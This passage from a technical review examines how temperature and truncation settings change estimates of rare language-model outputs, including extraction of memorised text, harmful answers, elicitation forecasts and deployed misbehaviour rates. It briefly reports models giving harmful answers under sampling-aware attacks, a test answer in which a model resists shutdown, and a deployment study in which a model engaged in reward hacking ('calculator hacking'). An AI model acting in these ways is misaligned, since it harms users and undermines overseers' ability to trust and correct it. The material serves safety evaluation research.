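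No setting was best for every number of attempts and every required chance of reproducing a passage. With one attempt and a required chance of 10 percent, the model could reproduce about 1.5 percent of the passages at k = 2, compared with 1.3 percent under greedy decoding and less than that at k = 40 and k = 80. As the number of attempts grew, the larger values of k overtook both k = 2 and greedy decoding. With a required chance of 90 percent, every k above 1 started below the greedy rate.

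The toy model shows why the order reverses. Going from k = 3 to k = 2 makes W 260 times as probable, because the top token gets a larger share of the retained mass at all fifty steps. The same change makes U impossible, because U needs the third-ranked token. With few attempts, only highly probable passages count, and a small k makes these more probable. Less probable passages also count when there are many attempts, but a small k makes many of them impossible.

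Top-p and temperature followed a similar pattern. Higher settings generally gave higher extraction rates once the number of attempts was large, but not at every n and P. Hayes and colleagues note that there is no strict order because changing a setting can raise or lower a token's probability.

Truncation also limited how many passages the model could ever produce. With k = 40, roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 passages had a probability of zero, and slightly fewer did with top-p at 0.9. The highest rate with k = 40 was 9.04 percent, and more attempts could not raise it much. Without truncation, every passage remained possible, although many would need an unrealistic number of attempts.

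As with harmful answers, the ranking of the models depended on the sampler. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, under greedy decoding. With k = 40, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues still consider a rate measured at one temperature useful to someone who runs the model at another, because the overall trends are regular and recalculating the rate takes little compute. Such a rate is a better guide for a large collection than for a single passage, which can go from impossible to likely when k changes.

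### The rare harmful answer

No published study appears to have measured a harmful behaviour with a per-draw rate below 1 in 1,000 at several temperatures or top-p values. Howard and colleagues unintentionally came close. On 103 harmful or borderline prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused under greedy decoding, the model did not refuse in 3 of 1,030 draws at T = 1, 14 at T = 1.5 and 82 at T = 2. The increase is clear, but the three non-refusals at T = 1 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.06 to 0.85 percent, and the count of non-refusals includes gibberish.

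The main obstacle is the number of draws required. Suppose a request has a harmful-answer probability of 1 in 10,000 at one temperature and 2 in 10,000 at another. An 80 percent chance of detecting this doubling takes roughly 250,000 draws at each temperature for that one request. Pooling many requests takes fewer draws per request, but it measures their combined rate and not the change in each one. In the invented example for Llama-3.1-8B, five requests supply 96 percent of all the harmful draws, so the pooled rate would mostly reflect those five. The harmful-answer probabilities of the other 227 could fall tenfold without changing it much.

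*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) fits a separate curve for each question, relating the chance of a correct answer to the temperature. To estimate the uncertainty in comparing temperatures, it repeatedly draws a random set of questions and scores every temperature on that same set, so that a few unusually easy questions can't favour one temperature. Applied to harmful requests, this design would show whether a higher temperature raises the rate of harmful answers for most requests or only for a few. Correct answers are common enough that such curves can be fitted from a manageable number of samples. For rare harmful answers, the samples would have to come from a proposal distribution that produces them more often, with weights computed for each temperature.

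## Does an estimate made at temperature one hold for a deployed model?

A developer usually has one estimate of how often a rare output appears, and the deployed model may use a different sampler from the one used for the estimate. Nobody appears to have measured a rare harmful behaviour under several samplers, so the developer has to work out whether the estimate still applies. The first step is to find out which sampler the estimate assumes. It is often not temperature one, because several of the best-known studies used greedy decoding.

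### The samplers behind published estimates

Wu and Hilton estimate how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice. Their method has a setting called temperature, but it shapes the search for prompts and has no effect on the output. To find prompts that produce a rare token, they draw each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(M_t(x) / T)

where p(x) is the prompt's ordinary probability and M_t(x) is the logit the model gives the target token. A small T concentrates the search on prompts with a high target logit, and importance weights then correct for the bias. Changing T makes the estimate more or less noisy, but it remains an estimate for greedy decoding. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens at temperature zero are an unrealistic test, because a developer could simply filter out a dangerous token.

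The estimated probability of a rare token can change a lot under a different sampler. Suppose a token is the top choice on one prompt in ten million, with a probability of 0.3 there and 1 in 100,000 on every other prompt. Under greedy decoding, its rate is 10^−7. At temperature one, its rate is its average probability over all prompts, about 10^−5, which is 100 times the greedy rate. With top-k at 40, its rate is about 3 × 10^−8 if it ranks below 40th on all the other prompts.

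Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also vary the prompt and decode greedily. They build prompts by a fixed random procedure from another model's vocabulary, and estimate how often these prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. At each stage, they keep the prompts with the most severe answers and explore similar ones. They then multiply together the share of prompts kept at each stage to estimate the probability. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Greedy decoding is another reason not to read the results as deployment rates, since Welleck and colleagues found endless outputs far more often under greedy decoding than under less restrictive samplers.

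The table shows which sampler each line of work assumes.

| Work | What is random | Sampler for the output |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | prompt | greedy |
| Parulekar and Liu | prompt | greedy |
| Eshra and colleagues | prompt | greedy |
| Dorman and colleagues | output | the model's own probabilities |
| Angell and colleagues | output | temperature one |
| Jones and colleagues, fixed sentences | prompt and output | temperature one |
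| Jones and colleagues, repeated sampling | prompt and output | temperature not stated |

Estimates from different rows are hard to combine. Parulekar and Liu suggest that their estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which are based on the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour under repeated sampling. But Parulekar and Liu's method uses greedy decoding, which makes that probability always zero or one, so it would first have to be adapted to sampled outputs.

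*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats each temperature as a separate case. Its example shows two 99 percent confidence intervals for the harm probability of the same prompt and model, one at temperature 0.7 and one at 1.0.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues wanted to know what a large deployment would reveal that a small test doesn't. They call a prompt's event probability its elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test set is unlikely to include them. The method forecasts how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts:

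1. Compute the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Turn it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a, and turn it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of the theory's three standard types, log S is close to linear for high scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type but don't prove that it applies.

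For the main tests, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low 34 percent of the time, versus 72 percent for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also report that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

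These forecasts use the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, and Jones and colleagues define the corresponding aggregate risk for one answer per prompt, sampled at temperature one. The forecasts therefore don't directly estimate the risk for a system that runs at another temperature or uses top-k or top-p truncation.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted how often sampled answers contained a key piece of the dangerous information. They sampled 100 answers per prompt, or 500 where few contained it. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. However, they don't state the temperature, so nobody can convert these results to another sampler.

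Angell and colleagues have since replaced the fixed sentences with importance-weighted estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They used extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on prompts they hadn't tested. Their forecasts also start from temperature one.

### What a new temperature does to the forecast

Jones and colleagues report no forecasts for other temperatures. One can derive such forecasts from their formulas under certain assumptions, but no experiment appears to have tested the results.

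The simplest assumption is that temperature raises each elicitation probability to the power 1/T and does nothing else. Then −log p becomes (−log p) / T, and the score becomes

ψ_T = −log((−log p) / T) = ψ + log T

Every score moves by the same amount, log T, so the fitted line shifts sideways and keeps its slope. The forecast score also moves by log T, which raises the forecast probability to the power 1/T.

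Suppose the highest elicitation probability at temperature one is 10^−12 among 1,000 prompts and 10^−6 among 100,000. On the fitted line, the exponent halves with every hundredfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | T = 1 | T = 0.5, powers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−12 | 10^−24 |
| 100,000 | 10^−6 | 10^−12 |
| 10 million | 10^−3 | 10^−6 |

With this line, a deployment at T = 0.5 needs 100 times as many prompts as one at T = 1 to reach the same risk. Even T = 0.7 would make a one-in-a-million forecast 370 times smaller. The forecasts are typically off by a factor of 50, so ignoring the temperature could cause the larger error.

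But the assumption leaves out the normalizers. Below temperature one, each step's normalizer is less than one, and dividing by it makes the output more probable than the power rule predicts. In the toy model at T = 0.5, the rule gives V a probability of 0.000013, but the true value is 0.00016. Its value for W is too low by a factor of about 10^18. The rule can even get the direction of the change wrong. For one token, the rule lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.36, but the true probability rises to 0.83.

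For one exact output without truncation, the power rule therefore gives a lower bound when the temperature falls and an upper bound when it rises. These bounds don't apply to a behaviour with many wordings. In the earlier example, a model gives a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, in one of 100 wordings with different opening tokens. At T = 0.5, the power rule gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 980,000.

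Normalizers also move the scores off a straight line. Suppose they make the harmful sentence 1,000 times more probable than the power rule predicts, for every prompt. The three values for T = 0.5 in the table become 10^−21, 10^−9 and 10^−3. A line through the scores for the first two would forecast 0.00014 for ten million prompts, about a seventh of the correct 10^−3. In practice the correction would differ from prompt to prompt, so the ten highest-scoring prompts at temperature one might not be the ten highest at T = 0.5. A developer would have to rescore every test prompt at the new temperature and fit the line again.

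A good fit doesn't show that the scores came from the right sampler, because the method can be applied to any list of scores. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) even applies it outside language-model behaviour.

Converting an aggregate risk to another temperature requires the elicitation probability of each prompt, because sets of prompts with the same total can change by different amounts. A thousand prompts with elicitation probabilities of 0.001 have an aggregate risk of 63 percent, and so does a single prompt with a probability of 0.63 among 999 harmless ones. Under the power rule at T = 0.5, the risk falls to 0.1 percent for the first set and 40 percent for the second.

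### What truncation does to the forecast

If truncation removes a token that the harmful sentence needs, the prompt's elicitation probability becomes zero and its score becomes minus infinity. Suppose this happens to 99 percent of prompts, regardless of their scores, and that the gain from rescaling is negligible. The slope then stays the same, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is only as bad as the worst of 1,000 was before, so the forecast in the example falls from 10^−6 to 10^−12.

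Prompts with high scores should survive more often than others, because a probable sentence contains fewer unlikely tokens. The slope would then change too, and the forecast would fall by less. The method needs ten scores to fit the line, but if only 1 percent of 500 test prompts survive, five scores remain.

One result from Jones and colleagues holds at any temperature. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, and one acceptable answer. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and measured the share of system prompts for which the misaligned answer had a probability above 0.5. If the two answers have essentially all the probability, changing the temperature never changes which is more probable, so the share stays the same. Top-k, top-p and min-p also preserve the share, because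 they never remove the more probable answer.

The chance of drawing the misaligned answer does change with the sampling settings. If it is 4 percent at temperature one, it is 0.17 percent at temperature 0.5 and 17 percent at temperature two. At temperature one with top-p set to 0.95, it is zero.

### How far apart can two truncation rules be?

*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) bounds how much the probability of any outcome can differ between two truncation rules. Top-k, top-p, min-p and most other rules keep the most probable tokens down to some cutoff, so at any step one of the two kept sets contains the other. Khanbayov and Kurban found no exception in almost a billion logged cutoffs. The result doesn't cover a few rules that rank tokens by something other than probability.

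Because the sets are nested, both samplers can use the same random draws. At each step, the sampler with the larger kept set draws a token. If the token is also in the smaller set, both samplers use it, and otherwise the stricter sampler draws again and the two texts part ways. The chance that they agree at a step is

r_t = smaller retained mass / larger retained mass

and the chance that they part within L tokens is

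1 − average of (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_L)

where the average is over texts generated by following the stricter sampler at each step. Two identical texts have the same outcome, so the probability of any outcome can differ between the samplers by at most the chance that the texts part. Khanbayov and Kurban call this number the separation certificate.

In the toy model, the base sampler retains all the probability and top-p at 0.9 retains 0.95. Over three tokens the certificate is 1 − 0.95³, or 0.143. V's probability differs by only 0.0036 between the two samplers, but the probability that a text contains the fourth- or fifth-ranked token differs by the full 0.143, so no smaller bound would hold for every event. Over fifty tokens the certificate rises to 0.92.

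Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95 on grade-school math problems, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The certificate was 0.722 at 256 tokens and 0.945 at 1,024. When both samplers used the same random draws, their texts differed in 73 percent of cases at 256 tokens and 93.5 percent at 1,024, close to what the certificates predict.

Texts that diverge can still reach the same answer. At 256 tokens, the accuracy of the two samplers differed by only 1.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.4. Across eight pairs of samplers, accuracy never differed by more than 2.3 points, although the certificates ranged from 0.17 to 0.99.

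We can't infer much about a one-in-a-million event from either result. If a harmful output of 256 tokens has a probability of one in a million under top-p at 0.95, the certificate only bounds its probability under min-p at 0.05 between zero and about 0.722, so the output could become 722,000 times more common. The measured accuracy gap of 1.7 points doesn't help either, because it is 17,000 times larger than the output's probability under top-p.

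Even with more similar settings, top-p at 0.98 and 0.99, the certificate was 0.437 at 256 tokens. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's formula, retained masses must agree to about one part in 10,000 at an average step to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1 over 1,024 tokens. Three pairs they had matched for average retained mass missed this target by factors of 130 to 261. Under the same formula, guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a million takes agreement to about one part in a billion.

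Sharing random draws between two samplers also means fewer runs are needed to measure the difference between them. On the math problems, it cut the variance of the measured accuracy gap by up to a factor of 3.8 compared with sharing only the prompts. But it doesn't make rare outputs appear more often, so a one-in-a-million output would still almost certainly not appear in a thousand paired runs.

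A bound on the ratio between the probabilities with and without top-p is more useful here. At temperature one, top-p can multiply the probability of an L-token text by at most p^−L. The same limit applies to a behaviour whose wordings are all at most L tokens long, because it applies to each wording. If a harmful answer of up to 500 tokens has a probability of one in a million under the base sampler, top-p at 0.999 can raise it to at most 1.65 in a million. At 0.99 the limit is 1 in 6,600, and at 0.95 there is no useful limit. If the first ten tokens already determine that the answer is harmful, only those ten count, and the limit at 0.99 is 1.1 in a million.

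Truncation can make some wordings impossible, so an estimate from the base sampler sets an upper limit on the truncated system's rate but no lower limit. An estimate from the truncated system sets a lower limit on the base rate but no upper limit. For example, if the rate is 1 in 1,000 under top-p at 0.99, with answers of up to 500 tokens, the base rate is at least 1 in 152,000.

Khanbayov and Kurban applied a temperature of one before truncation in all their experiments. Their method can also compare samplers with different temperatures, but the agreement at each step is then no longer a simple ratio of retained masses. This comparison would still bound the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio.

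### The case for temperature one

An estimate made at temperature one without truncation describes the model's own probabilities. Two laboratories with different software and default settings can therefore use such estimates to compare their models, provided they also use the same prompts and judge. Eshra and colleagues fix one prompt distribution and argue similarly that this lets models be compared, even though no real user population matches it.

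Developers can also reweight base outputs to estimate probabilities under a stricter sampler, but they can't do the reverse. This matters most for open models, because the developer can't know which settings other people will choose.

However, temperature one isn't always the worst case. In the toy model, W is far more common at low temperatures. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* gives a real example with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received at least one harmful answer.

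| Temperature | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

Greedy decoding looks the most dangerous with one answer per request, but temperature one looks more dangerous than 0.7 with 100 or more. If users can choose the temperature, the relevant figure is the highest rate over the allowed range, and a developer has to measure at several temperatures to find it.

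### The case for the deployed settings

Users of a hosted system see rare outputs at the rate its actual sampler produces them. If they can't change the sampler's settings, an estimate made at temperature one describes a system that none of them use. Measuring the deployed system also captures the effects of the sampler's order of operations, numerical rounding and software faults, which a calculation from the model's probabilities can miss.

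*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such details matter. The team at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these responses to predict the rate after release. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

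The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which removed differences in what users asked. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and production. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

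Williams and colleagues list differences in the sampling pipeline as one possible source of the mismatch, but they treat realistic simulation of tools, such as web search, as the main challenge. Their results support testing in the production environment as a whole, but don't show how much temperature or truncation contributed.

Direct measurement would also miss most one-in-a-million events, because the study's threshold for detecting a new type of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000. A rate measured at the deployed settings becomes outdated when the developer changes them.

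A developer with full access to the model can report both rates. It can draw outputs at temperature one without truncation, save their log-probabilities, publish the rate and reweight the outputs for the deployed sampler. It can then check the reweighting on behaviours common enough to count in production. If the outputs are long and the deployed temperature is much lower, reweighting fails and the developer needs new draws. For a hosted system with fixed settings, the deployed rate should be the main figure, with the rate at temperature one as a reference. For an open model, the main figure should be the rate at temperature one, and the developer should add results for the settings people are most likely to use.

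### A transfer checklist

The checklist applies when the model, the prompts and the judge stay the same. A new model version requires a new estimate, as does switching reasoning on or off. In the table, p is the top-p threshold and L is the largest number of tokens needed to determine whether an output counts.

| Available figure | System of interest | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under any sampler | Same settings, software and order of operations | Use it unchanged |
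| How often the model ranks one of two answers first | Any temperature, with or without top-k, top-p or min-p | Use it unchanged, but not as the rate of drawing that answer |
| Rate at temperature one, no truncation | Temperature one with top-p | Multiply by p^−L for a ceiling; the rate may be zero |
| Rate at temperature one with top-p | Temperature one, no truncation | Multiply by p^L for a floor; there is no ceiling |
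| Probability of one exact output at temperature one, no truncation | Another temperature, no truncation | Raise it to the power 1/T for a floor if T is below one, or a ceiling if T is above one |
| Probability of one harmful wording | Same sampler, any harmful wording | Treat it as a floor |
| No hits in n independent draws | Same sampler | Treat 3/n as a ceiling with 95 percent confidence |
| Rate of a behaviour at temperature one | Another temperature | Reweight saved outputs or draw new ones |
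| Rate under greedy decoding | Any sampler with randomness | Draw new outputs |
| Rate at temperature one, no truncation | Temperature one with top-k or min-p | Reweight using the retained mass at each step |
| Forecast of the worst prompt | Any other sampler | Rescore every test prompt and fit the line again |
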